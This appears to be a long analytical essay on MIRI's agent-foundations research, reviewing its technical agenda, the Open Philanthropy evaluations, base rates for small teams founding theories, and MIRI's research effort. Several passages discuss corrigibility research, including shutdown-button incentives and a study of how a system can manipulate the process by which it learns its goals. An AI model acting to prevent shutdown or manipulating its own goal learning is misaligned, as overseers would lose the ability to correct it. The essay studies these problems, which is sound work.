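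On successors, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar showed in 2015 that a class of theorem-proving programs can reason about itself in a limited way without contradiction. Logical inductors also come to trust their later prices more than their current ones. This is some distance from the problem on the agenda, where a designer has to trust what a smarter successor will do, and that successor may not be an older version of the designer. Soares's unpublished 2018 solution to the tiling problem might close some of that gap.

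In work on correction, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed adjusting a system's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. The system then has no reason to prevent or cause the press, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and Fallenstein called the technique only a partial solution.

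By 2020 MIRI's public work had moved towards new ways of describing the problems, including Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. MIRI warned that its published work was not representative of its research as a whole.

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames replace the usual picture of an agent that sits apart from its environment and exchanges signals with it. A frame is a table with the agent's possible choices as rows, the environment's as columns and the resulting state of the world in each cell. The same situation can have many such tables, depending on what one counts as part of the agent. This allows one to define, for example, when one agent is part of another.

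Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. This probably applies to any system smaller than the world it lives in, since it has no room for a complete model. The reasoner can use a range of probabilities instead of exact ones and plan for the worst case within that range. Kosoy thought this would let people apply learning theory to many problems where it had seemed useless.

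### The agenda, problem by problem

The table compares these results with the fourteen technical problems of 2014. It also includes quantilizers and a 2020 study of value learning by three DeepMind researchers and Armstrong, who was then also a MIRI research associate. They worked out how a system can manipulate the process by which it learns its goals, and under what conditions it can't.

| Problem | Question in 2014 | Main result | Missing from that result |
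|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalised induction | How should a reasoner learn about a world that contains it? | Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism | A standard for which worlds count as simple, and a way to score the reasoner |
| Ontology identification | How can a system find what its goal refers to in its own model? | Examples and discussion | A general method |
| Theory of counterfactuals | Which available action is best? | Functional decision theory | A definition of what "would happen" |
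| Logical counterfactuals | What else changes if a program's output changes? | Cooperation by proof in simple games | A rule for inexact copies |
| Impossible possibilities | How can a limited reasoner approximate consistent beliefs about mathematics? | Logical induction | Guarantees for any particular day |
| Logical priors | Which starting beliefs about mathematics are good and possible to approximate? | Logical induction | A practical running time |
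| Vingean reflection | How can a system reason about a smarter one? | A reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs | Trust in a different and smarter design |
| Löbian obstacle | How can a system trust another that reasons as it does? | Limited self-reference in theorem provers | An extension to agents acting under uncertainty |
| Corrigibility | How should a system reason if it may be dangerously flawed? | Toy shutdown problems | A formal definition |
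| Utility indifference | Can goals switch on demand without a motive to cause or prevent the switch? | Armstrong's technique | A motive to keep the switch working |
| Domesticity | How can a system have a safe incentive to keep its impact low? | Quantilizers | A definition of low impact |
| Three value-learning problems | How can a system learn what its operators want and notice gaps in its examples? | Conditions that prevent manipulation of the learning process | A way to read preferences off a model of a person |

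A generous scorer could give MIRI full marks on two of the fourteen problems, impossible possibilities and logical priors. For these, Soares and Fallenstein asked only for something a limited reasoner could approximate, however slowly, and logical induction meets that standard. The other results are partial answers or better formulations of the problems.

The problems on MIRI's agenda differ in difficulty, and the two it came closest to solving are the most purely mathematical. Even solving every problem on the agenda would not have produced a sufficient theory of alignment. MIRI's results therefore don't mean that it was one-seventh of the way to such a theory.

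The value of partial answers depends on why someone wanted the research, and its supporters have given two reasons. The first is that clearer concepts might help developers foresee and fix problems in any kind of system, in which case several rows of the table already count as progress. The second is that people might use a precise theory to build an agent they fully understand, and hardly any of the rows count toward that until the theory is finished.

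### Twelve reviewers and five results

The table cannot show whether the results were impressive for the effort involved or worth having. Open Philanthropy tried to find out in 2016 with an unusually thorough review.

MIRI supplied five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered especially noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, including logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on theorem provers. The sample leaned towards work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its advisors, might have helped write.

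The other technical advisors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of the four advisors reviewed each written paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers. No external reviewer saw logical induction, because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who was responsible for Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, reviewed it after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda was supposed to make AI safer. At the end, the advisors and grantmakers met for a day to compare impressions.

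The advisors concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on the agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research they might fund. Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisors roughly estimated that the combined output was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They thought a supervised student would have been much more productive.

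There were exceptions. A reviewer of the theorem-prover paper thought it was impressive work that relatively few computer scientists could have done. Kosoy's unfinished draft on optimal predictors, a theory of how well a program with limited time can estimate things it can't compute, got very mixed reviews. Four years later, according to MIRI, a revised version by Kosoy and Appel appeared in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisors, was generally the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

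The advisors agreed most strongly that agent foundations would be especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within twenty years using deep learning. That period runs until 2036, and deep learning has produced the most capable systems so far, so this objection carries more weight now than it did then.

Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI is a poor measure of what the reviewers thought of the mathematics. Open Philanthropy considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000. It thought one could argue for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Some of its reasons for giving also had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been early to describe the alignment problem in depth, had helped other researchers get started, and had spent a lot of staff time on the review.

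### A prediction that fits both stories

MIRI had predicted much of this before the review. It told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Soares gave an 8% chance that external reviewers would call one of the logical uncertainty papers "good" on its own, and a 20% chance for another.

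He deserves credit for making a clear forecast that came true. But a team that had achieved little would have had good reason to make the same forecast, so the forecast's accuracy doesn't show that MIRI was doing well, though it might show that the reviews were a weak test.

Some invented numbers show how weak the unfavourable review would be as evidence if Soares was right. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that MIRI had made real progress, and thinks reviewers would be unimpressed 95% of the time if it hadn't. If even good work would rarely impress them, say 20% of the time, the review would lower the estimate only from 50% to about 46%. If they would recognise real progress 70% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 24%. The argument about the review was largely about how often reviewers would recognise real progress.

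Soares thought the papers were better than they looked. The proof in one of them took less than a week, but he said the hard part was what Scott Garrabrant had noticed beforehand. A good reasoner about mathematics should respect logical connections between statements and also learn from statistical patterns in which statements turn out to be true. Garrabrant saw that the most obvious algorithm for either ability rules out the other. Two of the reviewed papers each dealt with one of the abilities, and the effort to combine them led to logical induction. Soares thought the reviewers had mostly judged how hard the theorems were to prove once someone knew what to look for.

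This objection is partly right. Logical induction does combine the two abilities, so the simpler papers turned out to be steps towards something better. But reviewers in 2016 could only have known that by trusting MIRI's judgment about which research was promising, which was one of the things they were supposed to check.

Soares also complained about the selection. MIRI had originally proposed including its result on reasoners that can model other reasoners as powerful as themselves, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. He regarded this as an honest misunderstanding and took much of the blame. Dewey had kept asking which specific failure an AI system would show if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares had tried to answer, when he should have explained that MIRI didn't choose problems that way. Midway through the process, Dewey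 wrote down what he had understood, and it turned out that the two had misunderstood each other on many points.

Gregory Lewis, who later lost his bet on the funder's next review, was not persuaded. He found it hard to imagine a fairer assessment, given the external experts, the 100 hours Dewey spent and two reviewers who had worked with MIRI before. He thought that if even Dewey could not see the value of the research after all that, MIRI began to look more like a mystical tradition than a research group. But he thought the comparison with a graduate student was harsh, since the five results were only a selection of MIRI's work.

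A donor who knew Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics called the same comparison "bemusingly unfair". He could believe that MIRI's output matched that of the most talented of those students, but thought the wording suggested a much lower standard. He also argued that it is easier to make quick progress in an established field than to lay the groundwork for a new one, but he agreed that MIRI often wrote unclearly and that supervision might have helped. Luke Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI and was working at Open Philanthropy, said that his own reaction to the review was strikingly similar.

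### Dewey's 10%

Dewey returned to the subject in 2017 with a personal assessment of highly reliable agent design. He began with the best version of MIRI's argument he could find. It holds that people may be unable to correct an AI system once it becomes capable enough. It also holds that they will make many mistakes in designing the system if they don't have a satisfying account of how it should reason and decide, and that even minor mistakes could be catastrophic.

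Soares thought this was a decent summary but wanted to change the last step. He was worried about early choices that look small but make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language should mark the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. He also said that a serious flaw would most likely result in a system that didn't work, and that another likely result was a system its developers could see was unsafe.

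Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, but he doubted that better ones would help anyone build real systems. He had found no case of anyone using a complete description of ideal reasoning, derived from axioms, to design an AI system or to explain or fix a problem in one. His main example was AIXI, which had not been used in these ways, although two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him it inspired their work. Soares answered that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already had, and that the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon provided better examples of useful basic theory.

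Dewey thought an alternative based heavily on Christiano's writing was more promising. Developers would train AI systems to reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of. He didn't think the system would need perfect judgment, because even a rough understanding of people is enough to guess that they don't want to be killed. He admitted that little work had been done on the idea, that it might become much harder with systems far more capable than people, and that parts of MIRI's research might turn out to be necessary for it.

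He then estimated a chance of about 20% that highly reliable agent design would significantly help developers build aligned systems if it reached high maturity and people did relatively little other alignment research. Once he took the alternatives into account, his estimate fell to about 10%. He thought it would be wrong to put the chance that MIRI's views were closer to the truth than his own as low as 1%, because MIRI's researchers were thoughtful and had a good record of thinking about AI risk.

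Dewey's 10% is his estimate of the chance that the theory would significantly help if it were already mature, not of MIRI's chance of success. If a forecaster accepts that figure and gives a small team a 5% chance of producing a mature theory, the chance that the team produces one that significantly helps is 0.5%. Dewey also expected some of his arguments to be mistaken, and he thought MIRI's size at the time was about right for finding out whether its research deserved more support.

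Part of Dewey's doubt came from the research having so few strong advocates among AI researchers. He did not think this was just because MIRI was outside academia, since other topics it had promoted, such as corrigibility and value learning, had attracted prominent researchers, including Stuart Russell at Berkeley. MIRI's decision theory also had few supporters among philosophers, but Dewey was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy, mainly because of conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated it seriously. He knew of no similar group in AI who had studied MIRI's other work closely and been convinced.

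### One enthusiastic reviewer

Later in 2017, a machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety and an outstanding reputation in the field wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone comparably qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Largely because of this review, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years ($1.25 million a year), sooner than it had planned to reconsider MIRI's funding.

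It also increased its support because it had by then made several more grants in AI safety and was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy changed its mind much less than the funding suggests. Most of its technical advisors' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, but it now saw a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable.

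A funder can reasonably act on one such opinion. Suppose nine of ten advisors estimate a 0.1% chance that some research will prove extremely valuable, and the tenth estimates 20%. The average is about 2%, but it would be 0.1% without the tenth advisor. If the funder is willing to pay for anything above 1%, that one advisor has decided the matter, even though the other nine haven't changed their minds. At 2%, the research would still probably fail.

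The grant was also for general support, so MIRI could spend it on the 2017 programme, which the reviewer who praised logical induction had not assessed.

### How far the experts could settle it

The reviewers were good at the usual parts of reviewing, such as telling whether a proof was difficult, and they noticed that the theorem-prover paper was better than the others. They had much more trouble deciding whether the research was important, because that depended on what future AI systems would look like and when they would arrive, which they couldn't learn by checking proofs.

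Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, thought this was normal for a young field. She described ideas as moving from a glimmer in one person's mind to an intuition a few colleagues share, then to work that many people read but disagree about, and finally to work whose value everyone recognises. She thought nothing in AI safety had reached the last stage. She believed, following the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, that new fields often spend a long time without such agreement. If she is right, good work in a young field would be expected to divide people as logical induction has, but bad work probably would too.

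Longer study did not reliably persuade people either. Christiano had thought about the problems for years and was relatively favourable, while Dewey remained doubtful after long discussions with MIRI. The donor from Oxford said that MIRI had repeatedly failed to explain certain things to him and then succeeded more than a year later. For example, he once thought decision theory was mostly irrelevant to AI safety but came to see how it could matter. His experience suggests that a review lasting a few months can miss something real. However, people who find a line of research appealing are more likely to keep studying it, so the approval of those who know it best is weaker evidence than it looks.

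Open Philanthropy's 2016 verdict of limited progress resembles the one MIRI's Malo Bourgon gave in 2024, but they used different standards. Open Philanthropy's advisors compared a few papers with the work of a graduate student, while Bourgon compared a whole field with what it would take to prevent a disaster. A brilliant team could easily meet the advisors' standard without meeting Bourgon's.

Both sides also came to doubt that agent foundations would pay off if powerful AI arrived soon, the advisors in 2016 and Soares and Yudkowsky by 2024. They still disagreed about the alternatives. Dewey thought training systems on human reasoning was promising, while MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about nearly every approach they had seen. Reviewing MIRI's papers could not resolve that disagreement, because it is about whether other people's methods will work.

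## Choosing a base rate for foundational problems

Experts who read MIRI's papers closely still disagreed about their promise, so a forecaster needs a starting probability that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of MIRI. The ideal source would be a list of every small team that ever tried to found a theory, including the forgotten ones, but nobody has compiled one. The nearest substitutes are data on famous mathematical conjectures, estimates for ambitious technologies, accounts of people who did found a theory, and histories of grand programmes that failed.

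Base rates are easier to compare over a fixed amount of effort. Ten researchers working for ten years put in 100 researcher-years, probably a little more than MIRI spent on research between 2013 and 2020.

### Named conjectures

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone believes but nobody has proved. In 2014 AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence about the future of AI, recorded when each conjecture listed on Wikipedia was posed and when, if ever, it was settled, and it updated the list in 2020. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020), estimated that half of such conjectures are still open 117 years after they are posed. The chance of a solution stays about the same from year to year, at roughly 0.6%, or about 6% over ten years. Bergal's method accounts for the conjectures that are still open, and evidence on this subject rarely includes such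 failures.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used a similar Wikipedia list of 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60. Their best fit gave each open conjecture a 1% chance of being settled each year. That implies an average wait of 100 years but a half-life of only about 69, because a few very long waits pull up the average. They had little confidence in this figure. The number of new conjectures per year had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in step with the world's population, so a constant rate may not reflect large changes in how many people were working on them.

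They also gave a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, a famous question about which problems computers can solve quickly, by 2024, but nobody did. A constant 1% chance per year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the question, to 2024, but only about 11% over the twelve years that remained in 2012. A forecast for an old problem should count only the years that remain.

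Memory distorts both lists and can bias the rate in either direction. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the rate look too high. But Hisano and Sornette suspected that the lists leave out many conjectures that were solved within a few years or decades, since a problem usually has to stay unsolved for a while to become famous. That would make the rate look too low.

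The bigger trouble is that these are odds for the whole of mathematics. Any mathematician in the world can settle a conjecture, and a disproof counts as well as a proof. A conjecture also comes with an exact statement, which alignment still lacks. (The rates may date quickly too, now that AI systems have begun to solve open problems, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reported.)

### Ambitious research goals

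Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) estimates how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to arrive by a given date, relying as little as possible on what people believe about AI. The method starts with the chance of success in the first year of serious effort, for which Davidson favoured a figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a best guess of 1 in 300. In his model, this range gives a chance of success in the first ten years of about 1% to 9%, and his best guess gives about 3%.

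He drew on four reference classes:

- Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. For these he gave a cautious estimate of 1 in 300 and an optimistic one of 1 in 50.
- Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. He counted ten and expected fewer than half of one to arrive in a decade, which kept his figure below 1 in 100.
- Developments that transformed work and society. There have been so few that he put the limit at 1 in 130.
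- Mathematical conjectures, at 1 in 170, from the AI Impacts data.

Davidson thought the mathematical conjectures had the best data but were the least informative for his purposes, because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. They deserve more weight for alignment theory, because much of MIRI's agenda was mathematics and Bergal suggested the conjecture data for open theoretical problems in AI.

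Davidson relied most on the ambitious technologies, and the evidence for those is thin. In a supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he wrote that he would ideally have gathered data on how often such fields succeed. Instead he listed successes, such as antibiotics, powered flight and the atomic bomb. The average time to reach these milestones was 78 years. Because he had picked only successes, he divided his cautious estimate by three, which is a guess, to allow for the failures he had left out. His reviewers suggested a much less favorable class, ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply, though their list also included flying to the moon, which people have achieved.

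A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a forum post about Davidson's report, objected that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and can't have a sensible probability. The objection is fair, since research isn't a series of random yearly draws. But anyone who funds a team for ten years is acting on some probability of success, and with Davidson's method they at least have to write it down.

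The main problem with using Davidson's yearly chance for a small team is that it applies to a year of sustained effort by a whole scientific field.

### Founders of a theory

Claude Shannon published his theory of information in 1948 as sole author. Alan Turing also published his definition of computability alone, in 1936, and Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent one that year. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Each person publishes a key that others use to lock messages to them and keeps secret the key that unlocks those messages.

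This class includes only successes, so its success rate is 100%. It does show that one or two people can sometimes found a theory, so a forecaster can't dismiss a team just for being small. But founding a theory can leave a lot undone. Diffie and Hellman explained what a public-key system would have to do and gave a way to agree on a secret key, but they had no complete encryption scheme. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found one the next year. Shannon proved that codes can carry messages almost without error up to a certain speed, but he didn't show how to build practical ones, and engineers first came close to his limit in 1993, forty-five years later.

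James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson also worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography at the British intelligence agency GCHQ between 1970 and 1974, but the agency did not reveal this until 1997. A list of known founders can therefore omit some successes, though it surely omits far more failures.

Nate Soares relied on cases like these in 2018, when he wrote that, on his reading of history, deconfusions "regularly come from relatively small communities". His example was again Faraday and Maxwell, who fit the claim only loosely. Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831, the year Maxwell was born. Maxwell published his full set of equations in 1865, and Oliver Heaviside reduced them to their familiar short form in the 1880s. The three men built on one another's published work over half a century, with help from others such as William Thomson, but they never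 formed a team with a shared programme.

Soares's other examples took even longer. Joseph-Louis Lagrange published his reworking of Isaac Newton's mechanics 101 years after Newton's book, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy repaired calculus 137 years after Gottfried Leibniz first published on it. Soares also mentioned Archimedes, who did useful work of the same kind nearly two thousand years before calculus existed. If these examples are typical, small communities do produce conceptual advances, but a team with a ten-year deadline should not expect to be the one that finishes the work.

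### Programmes that missed their aim

Soares's list also included the formal foundations of mathematics. That subject did well, but the two programmes that did most to create it both failed to achieve their goals.

Logicists wanted to derive mathematics from pure logic. Gottlob Frege had nearly finished doing this for arithmetic when, in 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in his system. The set of all sets that do not contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it did not. Russell and Alfred North Whitehead then rebuilt the system in three long volumes, but they had to assume, for example, that infinitely many things exist, which few people would call a truth of logic.

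In the 1920s David Hilbert proposed to write all of mathematics as a formal system and then prove, by simple methods nobody could doubt, that the system was free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel ended that hope in 1931 by proving that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The much weaker methods Hilbert wanted to use are part of the system, so they can't prove it either. Gödel's result later blocked the simplest way for an AI system to trust its successor.

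Both programmes produced a great deal of lasting work. Frege invented most of modern logic. Russell avoided the contradiction by sorting objects into types, an approach that is an ancestor of the type systems in languages such as Haskell, which MIRI used in its 2017 programme. Hilbert's followers created proof theory. Hilbert also asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given statement follows from a set of axioms, and Turing defined computability to prove that there isn't one.

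Turing's paper counts as a triumph in a tally of founders, but as part of a failure in a tally of programmes that achieved their aims. Both programmes count as successes at producing formal results and at deconfusion, but neither achieved its stated aim.

Two cases are far too few for a rate, and these two are also a biased sample, because people remember logicism and Hilbert's programme for being so fruitful. Albert Einstein spent about thirty years, with a succession of assistants, looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism. He failed, and physicists have found little use for what he produced. Similar failures by less famous people are mostly missing from the history books.

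Hilbert's case also shows that a serious aim can turn out to be impossible. Davidson allowed for this by giving a weight of 10% to 20% to the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. A forecaster should probably give a similar weight to the possibility that no general theory of alignment exists.

### What the remembered cases leave out

Suppose that 1,000 small groups try to found a theory and 10 succeed, a rate of 1%. People remember only the successes, so somebody who asks whether small groups can found theories will hear ten stories of success and none of failure. If 500 groups had succeeded, a rate of 50%, the same person would probably still hear about ten, since nobody lists 500 examples in an essay. One would expect to hear the ten stories at either rate, so they don't help in choosing between the two.

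Remembering a few failures doesn't fix this. If people remember all 10 successes and 10 of the 990 failures, the rate among remembered groups is 50%. The correction is

true odds = remembered odds × (share of failures remembered ÷ share of successes remembered)

Here the remembered odds are 1 to 1, and multiplying them by the correction of 1/99 gives true odds of 1 to 99. At low probabilities, Davidson's division by three amounts to assuming that people are three times as likely to remember a success as a failure. That might be reasonable for a whole field such as nuclear fusion, whose failure to deliver cheap electricity is well known. But the correction seems much too small for groups of theorists, who can fail without anybody noticing.

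Good data can have the same problem. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. One or two people proved each of the first four, after waits of 60, 78, 8 and 24 years. This can't establish that tiny teams are good at settling conjectures, because the list includes only proved conjectures and doesn't show how many other pairs of mathematicians spent those decades without success.

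Even without a count of the failures, a forecaster can use Davidson's check on whether a rate would predict too many successes. If 500 small groups are trying at any time to give some confused subject its foundations, and a theory as important as Shannon's appears twice a decade, each group's chance is 0.4% per decade. Both inputs are guesses, but with 500 groups, a more hopeful figure of 10% would imply fifty such theories every decade, which is clearly more than actually appear.

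### Are small teams better at this?

The best-known evidence that small teams have an advantage comes from a study in *Nature* in 2019. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to separate work that opens a new direction from work that extends an existing one, and they did it with citations. If later papers cite a work and ignore the earlier research it built on, it has replaced that research to some extent. If later papers cite both, it has added to it. The score is

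D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the work itself, B the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only its references. It runs from −1 to 1.

Large teams' papers had slightly more citations on average, but disruption scores fell steadily as the number of authors rose. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reported that people working alone were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write one of the 5% most disruptive. Most of the difference remained in comparisons of papers by the same person in teams of different sizes.

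Several details make this less encouraging for MIRI than it first appears. A team here means the people who wrote one paper, so an institute of twenty people and a university department of two hundred can both produce work by teams of two. *Logical Induction* had five authors, which puts it in the group that did worse in the 72% comparison. In the 2017 version, small teams with money from large government funders were no more disruptive than large teams. Small teams' work also tended to succeed later, and the published abstract adds "if at all", which matters if the work has a deadline.

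Researchers have since argued about whether the effect exists. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) reports that Alexander Petersen and colleagues found larger teams slightly more disruptive after controlling for the numbers of references and citations. Lin and colleagues reproduced this result but attributed it to counting citations for only five years. When they counted for ten years or more, small teams were again more disruptive, which they attributed to small teams' work taking longer to gain recognition.

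In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie attribute the small-team advantage to larger teams' longer reference lists, which automatically lower the disruption score. Suppose ten later papers cite only the work, five cite both the work and its references, and five cite only the references. The score is 0.25. Now suppose the work had cited one more popular paper, which is also cited by three of the ten papers and by twenty others that don't cite the work. The counts become 7, 8 and 25, and the score drops to −0.025, even though the same 15 papers cite the work.

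Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors. Larger teams then scored higher, whether citations were counted over two years, thirty years or with no time limit. Huang and Xie also designed a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. Across about 47 million papers, the average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index ranked a Nobel paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one about 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the old index.

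This is strong evidence that the old index is unreliable, but weaker evidence that large teams are better. Deleting references at random can remove the paper that a large team built on, which would make the team's work look more original than it was. Huang and Xie acknowledged that deletion changes which predecessors remain. The new index also tends to rise with a paper's citations, and prizewinning papers have many, so it would help to know how well a simple citation count would do on the same test. Huang and Xie didn't claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive, and their study doesn't cover patents or software.

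Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou have suggested that the connections between collaborators matter, rather than the size of the team. They based this on a study of more than 14 million papers, according to *Small teams disrupt?* (2026), a blog post about their preprint. Until researchers agree on even the direction of the effect of team size, a forecaster should neither raise nor lower the base rate because a team is small.

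Even if Wu and colleagues were right about everything, their result would not make success likely for any one team. If 9,000 small teams and 1,000 large ones made 100 major advances, 80 of them in small teams, fewer than 1% of small teams would have made one, compared with 2% of large teams. Small teams would have made most of the advances only because there are so many of them. The 72% figure is also consistent with a low chance of success. If 4% of papers by five authors were among the most disruptive, about 7% of papers by single authors would be.

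"Most things are going to fail," said James Evans, who co-wrote the study, in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*. He advised funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts. If 100 independent teams each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

### Neglected problems

MIRI's supporters have a reason to think that base rates like these are too low for alignment. Yudkowsky made the general case in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argued that you can't expect to spot an underpriced share, because thousands of clever people are looking for one and will get rich if they find it. But in many other areas nobody gains by correcting an obvious mistake, so it stays uncorrected. One of his examples was his partner's winter depression. An ordinary light box had not helped, and he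 could find no study of using far more light. He filled their home with LED bulbs, and thought it worked.

Applied to research, the argument is that base rates come mostly from problems that many able people have attacked. A century without a solution is good evidence that a famous conjecture is hard, but the lack of a solution is very weak evidence when hardly anyone has worked on the problem, and a competent newcomer might find it easier than expected. In 2013, Yudkowsky based his "medium" estimate for MIRI mainly on this argument.

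A neglected problem has no long record of failure to suggest that it is hard, but that isn't evidence that it is easy. Suppose that a small team has a 10% chance of solving a foundational problem in ten years if it is among the easiest fifth, and a 0.1% chance otherwise. If nobody has tried a problem, a new team's chance is about 2%. If twenty similar teams have already failed, the problem is probably one of the hard ones, and a new team's chance is about 0.4%. The team is about five times more likely to succeed on the untried problem, but it will still almost certainly fail.

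Why people neglected the problem matters too. Academics had little to gain from working on the safety of machines that did not exist, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But some people, such as Holden Karnofsky, had considered the problem and decided that it was too early to work on it. Neglect for that reason is mild evidence that the problem is hard to solve now.

Parts of MIRI's agenda weren't neglected. Philosophers had argued about causal decision theory since the 1970s, logicians had studied self-reference since Gödel, and Haim Gaifman was working on probabilities for logical statements in 1964. Only the combination and the purpose were new. The long record of partial results on these older problems counts as evidence that they are difficult.

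One of Davidson's calculations supports a more careful version of the neglect argument. He treated each 1% increase in a field's total effort, rather than each year, as one more trial with the same chance of success. On that scale, going from 50 researcher-years to 100 gives as many trials as going from 5,000 to 10,000, so the first people in a field get far more trials for each year of work. But that rate falls quickly as work accumulates. A team that has failed for 100 researcher-years needs another 100 to get as many new trials as it had in the previous 50.

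### A range for each outcome

The ranges below are judgements, not measurements. They apply to a capable small team that spends about 100 researcher-years on a problem as broad as alignment, before anyone has seen its results.

| Outcome | Range | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A formal result on one subproblem | 80% to 95% | Even programmes that missed their aim produced important theorems |
| Deconfusion that lets others state the problem precisely | 5% to 20% | One or two people have sometimes managed it, but it often took generations |
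| A sufficient theory | 0.2% to 3% | Whole fields manage roughly 1% to 10% in ten years on comparable goals |
| A sufficient theory in time and in use | 0.02% to 1% | The theory also has to beat a deadline and win over developers |

The range for a sufficient theory starts from two estimates for entire fields, the 6% to 10% over ten years from the conjecture data and Davidson's 1% to 9%. A small team may be most of the field on a neglected problem, so its odds shouldn't be scaled down in proportion to its size. But the team has to define the problem before solving it, and it probably needs several major results instead of one. Dividing the bottom of Davidson's range by five and the top by three to allow for this gives 0.2% to 3%. The rough count of Shannon-sized theories gives 0.4% per group per decade, which falls inside that range, although its inputs are invented. Starting at 10% would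 require explaining why a few people working on a vaguely stated problem should do better than all of mathematics does on a precisely stated one.

Deconfusion gets a much higher range because it is a necessary step towards a sufficient theory and many teams would stop there. The upper limit is only 20% because deconfusion means stating the whole problem precisely. A precise account of one part, such as logical uncertainty, counts as a formal result instead.

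The last row is the chance that a finished theory both arrives in time and is used by developers, with an estimate of 10% to 30%. This is the least certain input because it depends on when dangerous AI arrives and who builds it, and no list of past discoveries contains that information.

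## Updating the odds on the record

The starting range of 0.2% to 3% is the estimated chance that a capable small team will produce a sufficient theory, before anyone has seen its results. MIRI has not produced one. How far that should lower the odds for the next team depends on how much work MIRI did, because three people failing for a year is much weaker evidence than twenty people failing for a decade.

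### How much effort MIRI spent

MIRI published no total for its researcher-years, but its annual reviews give enough staff numbers to estimate one. A year-end headcount overstates how much work a growing team did that year. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), Patrick LaVictoire joined in March 2015, Jessica Taylor in August, Andrew Critch in September and Scott Garrabrant in December, while Soares moved from research to running the institute. The team grew from three people to six that year but put in only about four researcher-years.

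MIRI had seven researchers by March 2017. Its *2018 in review* (2019) reports three more researchers than at the end of 2017. In December 2019, MIRI expected to have twenty by February 2020, including one on a six-month trial.

| Year | Research staff | Researcher-years | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About 3 | 3 | Not counted here |
| 2014 | 3 | 3 | Not counted here |
| 2015 | 3, rising to 6 | 4 | $1.65 million |
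| 2016 | 6, rising to 7 | 6 | About $1.9 million (forecast) |
| 2017 | 7, rising to about 11 | 9 | Just under $2.1 million |
| 2018 | About 11, rising to 14 | 12 | Just over $3.75 million |
| 2019 | About 14, rising to 19 | 17 | About $6 million |
| 2020 | About 20 | 20 | Slightly above $7.4 million |

The total is 74 researcher-years, half of them in 2019 and 2020.

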